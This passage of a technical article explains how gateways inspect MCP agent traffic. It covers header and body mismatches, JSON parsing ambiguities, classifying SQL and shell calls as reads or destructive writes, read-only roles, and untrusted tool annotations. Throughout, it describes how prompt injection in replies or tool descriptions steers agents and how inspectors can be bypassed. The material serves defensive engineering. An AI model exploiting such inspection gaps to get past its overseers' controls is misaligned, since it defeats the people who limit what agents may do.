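`Mcp-Param` headers are optional for the server. To use one, the server adds the property `x-mcp-header`, with a name of its choice, to a parameter in the tool's definition. Clients must then copy that argument into a header. Here the storage server has marked `account`, so the request carries `Mcp-Param-Account: acme-finance`. A gateway could allow `upload_file` only when that header names the company's account, which would let the morning's upload through and block the afternoon's without parsing the body.

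These headers save the parsing, not the decryption, since TLS encrypts them too.

The server also decides which arguments to copy into headers. In the specification's example, a database tool copies the region into a header and leaves the SQL query in the body. Only strings, integers and true-or-false values at a fixed position in the arguments qualify, so an item in a list cannot have a header. Passwords and personal data should stay out of headers, because proxies can read and log the values.

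HTTP headers can't safely hold every character. When a value contains accented letters or line breaks, or starts or ends with a space, the client encodes it in Base64, which represents any data in plain letters, digits and a few symbols. It puts fixed markers around the result. A region named São Paulo would arrive as:

```text
Mcp-Param-Region: =?base64?U8OjbyBQYXVsbw==?=
```

A rule that compares this header with "São Paulo" will not match, and Körbächer points out that it will fail silently. The inspector has to decode the value first, and should reject the request if decoding fails.

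The two copies of a copied field can differ, so the Model Context Protocol specification requires every server that processes the body to compare them after decoding and to reject the request if they disagree or if a required header is missing. The server returns HTTP status 400 and the JSON-RPC error code -32020 (`HeaderMismatch`).

The headers were first proposed in SEP-2243, which remains online as a historical record. An inspector built from that text would get several details wrong. The proposal gave the mismatch error the code -32001, which Model Context Protocol's list of changes renumbers to -32020. It allowed marked parameters at any depth in the arguments, while the final specification excludes those inside lists or conditional parts of the definition. It also required `Mcp-Method` on notifications, which are one-way messages. The final specification leaves the headers for notifications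 undefined, and its core protocol includes no notifications that a client would send over HTTP.

### When is a header rule safe?

The Model Context Protocol's SEP-2243 is meant to let intermediaries act on headers without reading the body, and it lists web application firewalls and authorization products among those that can use the headers. But it also forbids intermediaries to treat the header values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions.

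The header may be an accurate copy of a bad argument. A language model chose the storage account, and a prompt injection may have influenced the choice. If a gateway granted access to a customer's files because a header contained that customer's number, a manipulated agent could supply the number. For this reason, SEP-2243 requires an independent check against the authenticated user's permissions. The rule for the storage account doesn't have this weakness, because it compares the agent's choice with a fixed value and grants nothing based on that choice.

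The header may also not match the body, because the client writes both. If they name different accounts, a gateway that reads only headers applies its rule to one account while the server may upload to the other. The rule is therefore reliable only if something that reads the body checks that the header matches it.

If the organisation runs the server itself, the server can make that check, and an administrator can send a test request to confirm that it rejects mismatches. With an outside server, the organisation depends on software it cannot examine. Posta argues that many vulnerabilities in other protocols came from assuming that someone else would make the check, and concludes that a proxy which reads only headers is "actively unsafe". Posta writes for agentgateway, a project whose product parses bodies, and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound where nobody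 has tested the server.

Older protocol revisions have no such check, so the specification advises intermediaries that enforce rules on headers to reject any request whose `MCP-Protocol-Version` does not name a revision that requires validation. Körbächer urges operators to add this guard at once. It is necessary, but it tests the version the client declares, not the versions the server supports. According to the compatibility guidance, an old server may process a modern request under the old rules if the method exists in both generations. An operator who relies on header rules should therefore also confirm which versions the server supports.

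Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* sensibly proposes that an inspector can always refuse a call based on its headers, but should parse the body before allowing a sensitive call. Refusing on headers is safe because either they are accurate and the call breaks a rule, or they are false and the server should reject the call anyway. Tigera sells an agent gateway too, but this is the cautious reading of the specification. The headers remain useful for routing, rate limiting, logging and refusing calls early without parsing the body.

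An inspector that distrusts the server must therefore parse the body itself, but this protects only against a dishonest client. A hostile server can offer a tool named `get_weather` that does something else, and the name will still match in both places. The arguments remain informative in that case because they show what data is about to leave.

### One reading of the JSON

Parsing the body helps only if the inspector and the server interpret it the same way. JSON does not guarantee this, because an object may contain the same name twice with different values. Some parsers keep the last value, and others report an error. The standard *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) only recommends against duplicate names, and a second JSON standard, ECMA-404, has no such recommendation. Someone reported this difference between the standards in October 2025, but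 the report was rejected the next day (RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2025), so the ambiguity remains.

An inspector and a server may also handle letter case differently. JSON-RPC treats `method` and `Method` as different names, but the official Go library for MCP accepted field names in any letter case before version 1.3.1, according to *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. An inspector that followed the standard could have overlooked a field that the server then used. GitHub rated the flaw 7.0 (high). Docker Scout's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* reports that the new parser introduced by the fix also matched some names too loosely. If a name occurred twice, the parser used the last value.

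The fault can be in the inspector instead of the server. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes how Envoy AI Gateway altered messages because it did not read JSON-RPC as the standard specifies. This could have bypassed one layer of protection in a system with several.

The safe default is to reject any message that can be read in two ways. For duplicate names, this should apply throughout the message, including the arguments. The rule on letter case should cover only the protocol's own fields, because a tool may legitimately have parameters that differ only in case. An inspector could instead repair the message by keeping one value and writing fresh JSON for the server. But repair adds its own risk, as the Envoy flaw shows, and an honest client does not need to send ambiguous messages. After rejecting those, the inspector can forward the original bytes of the rest.

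JSON-RPC allows a client to send several requests in one list, called a batch, but MCP permitted this for only a few months. *Atlas survey* (2026), a technical summary of the protocol, dates the addition to revision 2025-03-26 and the removal to 2025-06-18. Some servers assume the earlier revision when the version header is missing. An inspector that expects a single object might find no method in a list and let it pass. Rejecting every list is safe under the current revision. If an organisation must support the earlier one, the inspector should check each request in the batch and refuse the whole batch if it would refuse any of them. *feat(l7): add JSON-RPC policy enforcement* (krishicks, 2026), a code change for a proxy around sandboxed agents, takes this approach.

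Request body size will probably cause the most trouble in daily use. An inspector has to hold the body in memory while reading it, so it needs a size limit to prevent a few huge requests from exhausting that memory. Envoy's filter accepts 8 KB by default, can be set to at most 10 MB, and rejects bodies over the configured limit with HTTP status 413. The 2.1 MB report in the earlier example is more than 250 times the default, so both uploads, including the legitimate one, would fail under the default limit.

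An inspector can't handle a large message by reading only the beginning, because the fields of a JSON object can come in any order and the tool's name may follow a very long argument. The inspector should refuse messages that exceed its size limit, and the operator should raise the limit for the servers that need it. The same applies to deeply nested JSON, which can take a lot of computation to process even when it is small in bytes. The specification sets no limit on header size, though common web servers do. SEP-2243 cites limits of about 8 KB for Apache and 128 KB for Cloudflare, and advises rejecting oversized headers before any decoding.

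### Arguments and tool definitions that change

Once the message has one agreed reading, the inspector can check the arguments. Each tool's definition includes an input schema, which describes the parameters the tool accepts in the JSON Schema language. The schema for `upload_file` might require an account, a file name and the content, all strings.

The schema also shows which header belongs to which argument. `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` always correspond to the same two fields, so any parser can check the headers against them. But the server chooses the name of each `Mcp-Param` header, so `Mcp-Param-Account` could mirror a parameter named `dest`. Without the current definition, an inspector cannot verify these headers or notice that one is missing.

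Tool definitions can change, and the client doesn't repeat them when it calls a tool. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the reply to `tools/list` may also depend on the caller's credentials and may arrive in several pages. The reply includes `ttlMs`, a hint of how many milliseconds the list will stay fresh, but the server can change a tool sooner. It should then notify the clients that have subscribed to such changes. An inspector that only watches traffic may see neither the notice nor the new list until a client requests it.

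The inspector should therefore keep its own copy of the definitions for each server and set of credentials, and fetch a new one when the old one expires or a change notice arrives. If a call names an unknown tool or doesn't fit the stored schema, the safe default is to fetch the list once more and refuse the call if it still doesn't fit. If a tool's definition has changed, the inspector should hold calls to that tool until a person or rule approves the change. This will delay legitimate work whenever a vendor fixes a typo in a description, but the model reads those descriptions, and Körbächer warns that a tampered one can act as a prompt injection. A shared cache that stores a tampered description will serve it to every client until the entry expires.

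An inspector that caches the list must also check its `cacheScope` field, which is either "public" or "private". A private list belongs to one set of credentials, and an inspector that stored it for everybody would apply one customer's definitions to another's calls.

Schemas can be harmful because an outside server writes them. A schema may refer to definitions at a web address, and an inspector that fetched them automatically would contact whatever address the server chose. The specification prohibits automatic fetching and recommends rejecting a schema that is incomplete without those definitions. It also recommends limiting a schema's depth and the time spent checking it, because complicated combinations of conditions can take a long time to check. The 2026 revision made these limits more important by allowing all of JSON Schema 2020-12.

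A call can match the schema and still be unacceptable. The company's account and the stranger's account are both strings, so both uploads pass the schema, and only a rule about the value can distinguish them. A SQL query is also a string, whether it reads a table or deletes it. Many schemas also permit arguments they don't mention, because JSON Schema allows extra properties unless the author rules them out. An inspector may therefore have to be stricter than the schema and refuse undeclared arguments for sensitive tools.

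### Requests that take several rounds

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a server that needs more information to finish a call replies with the result type `input_required` and a set of questions. The client collects the answers and resends the original request with the answers attached and a new ID number. The server may also include `requestState`, a string that the client must return unchanged and not try to interpret. This string lets any machine behind the server's address continue the work without stored data.

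In Google's example, the server asks the user to confirm the deletion of three files and includes the state `eyJzdGVwIjoxLCJmaWxlcyI6WyJhIiwiYiIsImMiXX0=`. This string is a Base64-encoded JSON object containing a step number and the file names a, b and c. A real server might encrypt the string, and an inspector could then see that someone had agreed to a deletion but not which files would be deleted.

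The example as printed would also violate the specification, because a client could edit the list of files. Servers must protect the state against tampering, for instance with a cryptographic signature, whenever it affects what the server does. The specification also recommends tying the state to the user and the original request, and giving it a short expiry time. An inspector cannot confirm from outside that a server does any of this.

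It can still do a good deal without opening the string:

- It should treat the second request as a new one and apply every rule again, since nothing guarantees that the arguments have stayed the same.
- It can store a fingerprint of each state it passes on, together with the user, the tool and the arguments. If the state returns with a different user or different arguments, or if the inspector has no record of it, the safe default is to refuse.
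- If a rule depends on a value that appears only in the opaque state, the inspector should refuse the call or require the server to repeat the value as a readable argument.

Keeping fingerprints brings back some of the bookkeeping that the new revision was meant to remove. Several copies of an inspector have to share them, or a legitimate second request may reach a copy with no record of the first. The inspector should also expect a server to send a state without any questions. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a busy server can do this to postpone work. A client that then sends the same request again is behaving correctly.

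A confirmation reaches the server as the word "accept" in a message from the client, which doesn't prove that a person gave it. The questions, which go from the server to the client, can contain instructions for the model. One kind, called sampling, asks the client's model to generate text from a prompt that the server supplies. Sampling is deprecated in MCP but still works, so an inspector that checks only finished results for prompt injection would miss these prompts.

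### Replies and streams

Most injected instructions enter the agent's context through replies. Replies also contain the tool lists, and only an inspector that can rewrite replies can shorten a list. Posta describes a user who is allowed to call 2 of a server's 100 tools. If the proxy reads only headers, the model receives all 100 and wastes calls on the other 98, which the proxy will refuse.

Some inspectors don't check replies. The code change by krishicks, for example, checks the requests that an agent sends but relays every reply unchecked. It can block a forbidden upload, but it lets through a document containing the instruction to make that upload.

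A tool's result can include text, images, sound, embedded files and links to files that the client may fetch later. It can also include structured data, which the server should repeat as text for older clients. This creates another pair of copies that may disagree, and no mismatch error exists for them. An inspector cannot tell which copy the host will pass to the model, so it has to check both. It also has to check error messages, because the specification encourages clients to show a tool's errors to the model so that the model can correct itself. If the inspector cannot read some content, such as an image that might contain written instructions, the cautious default is to withhold it unless the tool is supposed to return that type of content.

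The server chooses whether to send a single JSON object or a stream of events. A stream lets it report progress before the final result, and a subscription to change notices may stay open for hours. If the inspector holds back a whole stream until it ends, progress reports arrive too late to be useful, and a subscription never gets through. If it forwards data as it arrives, the agent may have read half of a harmful message before the inspector recognises it. Servers are also supposed to use a header to request that proxies not hold streams back.

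An inspector can check an MCP stream one event at a time, since each event normally contains one complete JSON-RPC message. It can hold the event, parse it, and then forward or block it. A tool's result arrives as one message at the end, so the inspector can examine it whole. MuleSoft's gateway processes streams this way by default, while it holds ordinary JSON replies in full, up to a default limit of 1 MB. Fortinet describes a similar method for its web application firewall. Text spread over several progress messages could still escape a check of each event alone, so an inspector should keep recent events and check them together. If an event exceeds the size limit, the inspector should block all of it, including the part it has already read.

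Blocking a reply does not undo the action, so the inspector has to stop an unwanted change at the request. By the time it reads the result of an upload, the file is already in the other account. Cutting the connection at that point can cause a change to be made twice, because under the 2026 revision a client that loses a reply stream must send the request again under a new ID. The inspector should instead finish the exchange with a JSON-RPC error stating that the call may have run and that its result was withheld.

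## How can an inspector tell a read from a destructive write?

An inspector has to recognise a harmful write from the request, before the server acts on it. In ordinary web traffic, the HTTP method offers a clue, but MCP sends everything as POST. The inspector therefore has to look at MCP's own method, the tool's name, the arguments, or the effect on the database or other back-end system that the tool operates on.

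### Safe methods on the web

An HTTP method is safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", according to the standard quoted by thoughtbot. The client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. A method is idempotent if sending the same request twice has the same intended effect as sending it once. IANA's official list, the *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), marks GET as both safe and idempotent. DELETE is not safe, but it is idempotent because deleting a file a second time leaves it deleted.

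The definition covers only what the client requests, so the standard allows a server to attach side effects, even harmful ones, to a safe method. Most of these are trivial, such as an entry in an access log, but a badly designed site might delete a record whenever someone opens a link. An inspector that lets every GET through therefore relies on the server's developers having followed the convention.

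POST has the opposite problem, because developers use it for changes but also for searches that are too long or too sensitive to put in a web address. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2025) notes that nobody can tell that such a POST is only a search without knowing the particular server. Intermediaries must therefore assume that a POST changes something (InfoQ, 2026).

Their proposal became a standards-track document in June 2026, according to RFC Editor's *RFC 10008 on The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026). A QUERY request has a body, as a POST does, but the method is defined as safe and idempotent. For conventional web services, this lets an inspector recognise a complicated search as a read.

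The HTTP QUERY method doesn't help with MCP as it stands. Even if MCP adopted QUERY for read-only tools, the client would have to know in advance which tools were read-only. It would probably get that information from the server, so the HTTP method would only repeat the server's label.

### Two SQL calls with the same headers

The Model Context Protocol specification illustrates its headers with `execute_sql`, a tool that runs SQL on Google's Spanner database. The relevant parts of the request are:

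```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: execute_sql
Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1

"arguments": {"region": "us-west1",
              "query": "SELECT * FROM users"}
```

This call returns every row of the `users` table. Now suppose the agent sends a second call whose last line is:

```text
"query": "DELETE FROM users WHERE true"
```

This one removes every row. Spanner requires a `WHERE` condition on a deletion, and `true` matches everything.

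Both calls go to the same path with the same HTTP method, `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` and region header. If the client reuses its TCP connection, the five-tuple is the same too. The second request has a different ID number and is nine bytes longer, but neither difference indicates a deletion, since a read can be any length. Only the query string shows which call deletes data, and it appears only in the body.

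### What the method and the tool's name reveal

The JSON-RPC method is the easiest evidence to check, because an inspector can read it from a header. `tools/list` and `resources/read` only fetch information, so an inspector can treat both as reads if the server follows the protocol. `tools/call` covers everything else, from weather lookups to database deletions, so the method alone doesn't show whether a call is destructive.

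When a tool does only one thing, an inspector can use its name to tell a read from a destructive write. An administrator who has read the server's documentation can put `get_weather` on a list of reads and `delete_file` on a list of destructive operations. But the server chooses the name, as it does any label it attaches to the tool, so the name could be misleading. A name can also be accurate but incomplete. A tool called `sync_contacts` might only add missing contacts, or it might also delete contacts that are no longer in the other address book.

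General-purpose tools are even harder to classify by name, because `execute_sql`, a command shell and a browser controller can each read or destroy data. These tools make up a growing share of what developers install. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP server repositories and used a language model to sort them into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

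Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved action capabilities.

Stein used downloads as a proxy for usage, so the 65% figure is not the share of tool calls that are writes. A download records an installation, however often the agent then calls the tool, and the study counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Download figures were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, all distributed as packages through two public registries. Agents can use remotely hosted servers without downloading anything, and those are the servers whose traffic a network inspector would normally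 see.

"Action" is a broad category too, covering logging in, clicking on a web page and running code, all of which can leave the underlying data unchanged. To check the sorting, fourteen human experts each labelled 100 tools. Even with descriptions to read, they agreed with the language model 81% of the time. The trend is still clear enough to matter for inspection, since the tools gaining most in popularity are those whose names give an inspector the least information about a particular call.

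### Reading the SQL

For a general-purpose tool, the inspector has to interpret the arguments. The simplest way to classify SQL is by its first verb, which is enough to separate the two `users` calls. It fails on other valid statements. hoop.dev, which makes an access gateway for databases, gives this example in its documentation:

```sql
WITH d AS (DELETE FROM customers RETURNING *)
SELECT count(*) FROM d
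```

The statement deletes every customer and then counts the deleted rows, so it ends in what looks like a harmless count. `EXPLAIN` poses a similar problem. `EXPLAIN DELETE` only displays the database's plan for a deletion, while `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE` carries out the deletion to time it. hoop.dev therefore classifies a statement by its most serious effect, wherever that effect occurs in the text. This is the right principle, and it requires parsing the statement's structure.

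A parser can identify the function a query calls but usually can't determine what that function does. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT nextval('invoice_number')` looks like a read but uses up the next number in a sequence. A company might also write its own function, `close_account`, that deletes rows from five tables, and a `SELECT` that calls it would contain no sign of those deletions. Stored procedures present the same problem, and hoop.dev reports the commands that run them, `CALL` and `EXECUTE`, as "unknown".

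An inspector can keep a list of approved functions and treat a statement that calls any other function as unknown. It then needs a rule for unknown statements. For example, the guard in the database product Readyset cannot analyse statements that are over 64 KiB or extremely nested. By default, it logs writes it cannot analyse and lets them through, but an operator can choose to block them. Logging first is a sensible way to learn how much legitimate work blocking would interrupt. Blocking is the safer permanent setting for an agent with write access to production data.

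Even a perfect parser can't determine all of a statement's effects from its text. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created < '2020-01-01'` might remove nothing or ten million rows. Databases can also have triggers, which run extra commands after a change, and cascading rules, which delete dependent rows in other tables. The administrator defined these in the database beforehand, so they don't appear in the agent's request. An `UPDATE` that sets every customer's email address to blank destroys as much information as deleting the column, although no word in it means "delete".

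### Wrappers, shells and arbitrary code

Some MCP tools are thin wrappers around a web service. A tool named `api_request` might take an HTTP method, a path and a body as its arguments, then send that request to the service. An inspector can read the method from the JSON arguments to distinguish a GET from a DELETE, with the same caution as on the ordinary web.

But many services use POST for most operations and specify the operation elsewhere in the request. *Rules*, part of the documentation for Claw Patrol, a firewall for agents made by the software company Deno, has an example in which an agent changes a support ticket with a POST to `/api/admin.supportTickets.updateStatus`, where the verb is in the path. Another example matches on a JSON body in which `archived` is true, so a single field determines what the request does. An inspector needs to know these conventions for each service,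 and someone has to update its rules when the service changes.

Shell commands are less regular than SQL. An inspector can recognise `ls` as a listing and `rm` as a deletion, but it cannot classify `python cleanup.py` from the command alone, because the effect depends on the file's contents, which the agent may have just written. Interactive shells are even harder to inspect because the commands arrive one at a time over an open connection. Claw Patrol's example policy denies interactive shells in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, because its rules cannot evaluate them.

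Suppose the inspector could obtain the full program and all its inputs. It still could not have a test that always gives the right answer. Imagine a checker that decides, for any program, whether running it will delete the file `ledger.db`. Take an arbitrary program P and construct a second program Q in two steps:

1. Q runs P inside a simulation, where P cannot touch any real file.
2. If P finishes, Q deletes `ledger.db`.

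Q deletes the file if and only if P finishes. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore show whether P finishes, for any program P. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this in every case (the halting problem), so the checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

Despite this result, a checker can correctly approve a ten-line script that only adds up numbers and reject one that openly deletes a directory. For programs it can't settle, it must be able to return a third answer, "unknown". Refusing those programs will block some harmless work, and allowing them will let some destructive code run. The usual response is to restrict what the code can reach instead of predicting what it will do, for example by running it in a sandbox without credentials for production systems.

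### Enforcing the difference at the back end

The back end has information that no inspector on the path can get from the request. A database stores the definition of `close_account` and any triggers, and it can count the rows that match a condition. It can also run a deletion inside a transaction, which makes the change provisional until a final `COMMIT`. A server could report that a deletion would remove 40,000 rows, then undo it unless someone approves.

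*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) mentions dry runs, price quotes and reservations that expire as other ways for a tool to reveal an effect before it becomes final. However, the tool itself has to support them, because an inspector cannot add them.

A simpler approach is to give the agent credentials that do not permit the destructive operation. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could create a role for the agent and grant it one privilege:

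```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON users TO agent_reader;
```

An agent that connects with this role can read the table but cannot delete from it. The database also rejects the deletion inside the `WITH` statement, because it parses the statement itself and then checks privileges for each operation. This avoids the main difficulty with inspecting JSON, which was that a second parser might interpret the text differently.

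A read-only role in PostgreSQL may still be able to change data through a function that runs with its owner's rights rather than the caller's, so an administrator also has to review which functions the role may execute. The MCP server must also connect with the restricted role. If it uses one powerful account for every agent, the database cannot distinguish agents that should only read from those that may delete.

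This arrangement also makes tool names more useful. If an organisation runs its own server, it can offer `query_sql` with a read-only role and `change_sql` with a role that can write. An inspector can then allow calls to `query_sql` based on the name alone, because the database will reject any change an agent attempts through it.

In the talk *Security Firewall for Agents*, Deno's chief executive, Dahl (2026), recommends careful use of read-only credentials but describes how hard they are to manage across many services. Deno's agents respond to outages and have access to Postgres, Kubernetes, AWS, GitHub and Slack, among others. Each service has its own permission system, and access to one may open a route into another, as Kubernetes does to Deno's production database. An agent that repairs outages also sometimes has to change things, which a purely read-only role would prevent.

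According to Deno's *Claw Patrol*, the tool of that name sends agents' traffic through a tunnel to a gateway that terminates TLS and decodes the back-end protocol inside. The gateway extracts the SQL verb, tables and functions for Postgres and the analytics database ClickHouse. For Kubernetes, it extracts the verb, resource type and namespace (a named division of the cluster). The gateway can therefore check a database command even when the agent bypasses MCP and starts `psql`, the standard Postgres client.

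The documentation includes a sample policy for a Postgres database:

- It denies `drop`, `truncate`, `alter` and other changes to the structure or permissions of the database.
- It sends `insert`, `update`, `delete` and `merge` to a person for approval.
- It denies functions that read the server's files or connect to other databases.
- It allows ordinary reads.

In a recorded demonstration, Dahl told the coding agent Codex to delete the `users` table. Codex started `psql`, and the gateway rejected its `DROP TABLE` command. This shows that the mechanism works on a plain command, but not how often the gateway classifies more complicated SQL correctly. Deno describes the product as alpha software.

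Its documentation warns that the gateway allows a request that matches no rule, so each service needs a final rule that denies everything else. It also warns that the gateway treats the first verb in a statement as the SQL verb and finds it with a "best-effort lexer", a program that splits text into words and symbols without fully analysing its structure. A policy that relies on the verb should therefore be combined with a restricted database role. The gateway is stricter than Readyset's default on oversized requests, and denies a request if a rule needs text beyond the first 1 MiB.

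The gateway can decode Postgres only on connections that pass through it. When an agent calls `execute_sql` on an outside MCP server, that server opens the database connection inside its own network. An inspector on the agent's side then has only the SQL string in the request's JSON body to examine.

### Four properties of a write

Denying every write would make many agents useless, and sending every write to a person would soon exhaust the person. A policy can be more selective if it separates several properties that the word "write" combines. The following examples assume an ordinary business system with no special safeguards:

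| Operation | Removes or overwrites data? | Can someone undo it? | Same result if repeated? | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a customer's record | No | Yes, by deleting the note | No, it adds a second note | No |
| Replace a customer's address | Yes | Only with a copy of the old address | Yes | No |
| Add 1 to a stock count | Yes | Yes, by subtracting 1 | No | No |
| Delete a private file | Yes | Only from a backup | Yes | No |
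| Email a customer | No | No | No, it sends a second email | Yes |

Sending an email to a customer deletes nothing, but nobody can recall the email once the customer has read it. If "destructive" includes anything that people cannot readily undo, sending that email is as much a destructive write as deleting a file, and a rule that matches only deletions would miss it.

Trofimov and Novikov describe operations along five dimensions, which overlap with these columns:

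- **Idempotence:** whether repeating the operation has no further effect.
- **Invertibility:** whether another operation can undo it.
- **Externalization timing and control:** when the effect reaches the outside world, and whether the caller can hold it back.
- **Determinism:** whether the same call produces the same effect each time. A tool that uses a language model internally may not.
- **Commutativity:** whether two operations give the same result in either order.

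They argue that no single scale from reversible to irreversible can replace the five. Adding 1 to a count is not idempotent, since doing it twice adds 2, but it commutes with adding 5 because the total is the same in either order. Deleting a file is idempotent, since doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but it does not commute with creating a file of the same name, because the order changes the result. Commutativity is a property of a pair of operations, so an inspector cannot determine it from a single request.

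Idempotence matters whenever a reply goes missing. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a payment that succeeds but whose confirmation never arrives, so the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, it may pay the invoice twice, and if it requests a refund without checking, it may receive money for a payment that never happened. An MCP client faces this problem whenever a reply stream breaks.

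Whether an action can be undone can depend on details outside the request. In another of their examples, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. The booking call might have looked the same for a refundable ticket, with the fare terms recorded only in the airline's system.

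Reversing an operation does not reverse what other people did after seeing it. If an agent sends a supplier an offer and then withdraws it, the supplier may already have ordered materials, and the withdrawal does not cancel that order. The only reliable control for such operations is to hold the request until someone approves it.

An inspector can sometimes tell from the arguments whether a write adds data or overwrites it, since an SQL `INSERT` normally adds data and an `UPDATE` overwrites it. The other properties depend on backups, the terms of the service, or who receives the result, so an operator has to find them out for each tool and record them in the policy. A reasonable starting point is to allow and log writes that only add data and are easy to undo, and to hold the rest for approval. Operations that aren't idempotent also need a rule against automatic repetition.

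### When a read does harm

`SELECT * FROM users` changes nothing, but it puts every customer's details into the agent's context. A backup can restore a deleted table, but it can't make a disclosed password secret again. A policy that allows all reads and examines only writes would not reduce this risk.

Claw Patrol's sample policies treat some reads more strictly than some writes. They deny agents any access to Kubernetes secrets, the objects that store passwords and keys, but let agents create and delete temporary pods (groups of running programs) for debugging. A second language model reviews each `SELECT` on database tables that contain access tokens or other sensitive columns. It is instructed to deny queries that return the secrets themselves and to allow those that return only names, counts or dates.

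Reads can also overload a system. Readyset's guard flags queries without a row limit and queries that combine every row of one table with every row of another. An inspector therefore needs to know not only that a query is a read, but also what it will return and roughly how much work it will cause.

### What classification errors cost

Any classifier that works from the request will make mistakes, and their practical effect depends on how common destructive calls are. Suppose agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 2% are destructive. The classifier catches 95% of the destructive calls and wrongly flags 3% of the others. These figures are invented but would describe a fairly good classifier.

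| | Destructive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| Allowed | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier catches 190 destructive calls and misses 10. It also raises 294 false alarms, so only 39% of the calls it flags are destructive. If a person spends one minute on each flagged call, the review takes about eight hours. People who mostly see false alarms tend to approve faster, which would let through some of the destructive calls the classifier caught.

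As with the traffic classifiers, the proportion of false alarms rises as destructive calls become rarer. If 0.2% of calls were destructive instead of 2%, there would be roughly 16 false alarms for each real detection. Adjusting the classifier to flag fewer calls would reduce the false alarms but miss more destructive calls. The two errors also differ in severity, since a false alarm may delay a lookup by a few minutes while a single missed call may delete a table.

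The ten misses are also unlikely to be random. A classifier that does not recognise `close_account` as destructive will miss every call to it. All ten misses in a day could therefore be the same mistake, so an operator who finds one should add a rule for it at once.

Read-only credentials improve these figures by reducing the number of calls the classifier has to check. Suppose 8,000 of the harmless calls are reads by agents that never need to write, and the organisation gives those agents read-only roles. The back end prevents changes on those calls, so the classifier needs to check only the remaining 2,000, of which 200 are destructive and 1,800 are harmless. At the same error rates, it still catches 190 destructive writes and misses 10, but false alarms fall from 294 to 54. As a result, 78% of the flagged calls are destructive, and reviewing them takes about four hours instead of eight.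 The real error rates might be higher, because the remaining calls include the ones that are hardest to classify.

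## Can an inspector rely on what a tool says about itself?

The arguments of a tool call often don't show what the call will do, so an inspector may look to the server that offers the tool for more information. An MCP server can attach labels called tool annotations that describe how each tool behaves. It sends them with the rest of the tool's definition in its reply to `tools/list`.

### Four hints and their defaults

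A storage server might define a deletion tool like this:

```json
{"name": "delete_file",
 "description": "Delete a file from the account",
 "inputSchema": {...},
 "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false,
                 "destructiveHint": true,
                 "idempotentHint": true,
                 "openWorldHint": false}}
```

All four labels are optional. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains what each one means, what a client should assume if it is missing, and what a client might do with it:

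| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | A repeated call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

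If `readOnlyHint` is true, `destructiveHint` has no meaning, because there are no changes to describe.

Even a label set in good faith can mislead an inspector. A tool that emails customers only adds a message, so its author can fairly set `destructiveHint` to false, although nobody can unsend the email. Each label also applies to the whole tool rather than to individual calls, so `execute_sql` has the same label for `SELECT` and `DELETE`. If its author accurately marks it as destructive, every harmless query looks destructive too. The meaning of `openWorldHint` depends on where the server runs, since "outside" may mean outside the company's network or outside a single laptop.

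### Should anyone believe the hints?

The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That rule was a compromise. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered what a client could do with an annotation it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display name. The maintainers kept the annotations, called them hints, and let each client decide how much to rely on them.

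The blog post makes a reasonable case for keeping the labels. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login has reason to trust their labels, so it can let read-only tools run freely and require confirmation before a deletion. A policy engine, software that applies an organisation's rules to each call, can use a label as one piece of evidence among several, so a single false label need not decide whether a call is allowed.

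But the post also warns that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, and that labels don't help a model resist prompt injection. It recommends network controls or a sandbox for organisations that need a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

Hosmer's position is the right one for an inspector. Every default in the table is the cautious value, so a label that differs from its default can only loosen the inspector's treatment of a call. An inspector that applies the defaults and ignores labels from untrusted servers therefore loses no protection, though it will hold many harmless calls for approval.

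### What servers declare

The number of calls an inspector would hold depends on how many tools have usable labels. Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, on 27 July 2026. They sent an anonymous `tools/list` request to each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, 98,291 in total, and nearly all the others failed to connect. The researchers recorded the four hints for each tool, distinguishing an explicit "false" from a missing value, and did not call any tools.

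About three-quarters of the tools had at least one hint, but a single publisher, `pipeworx-io`, supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on each of them.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
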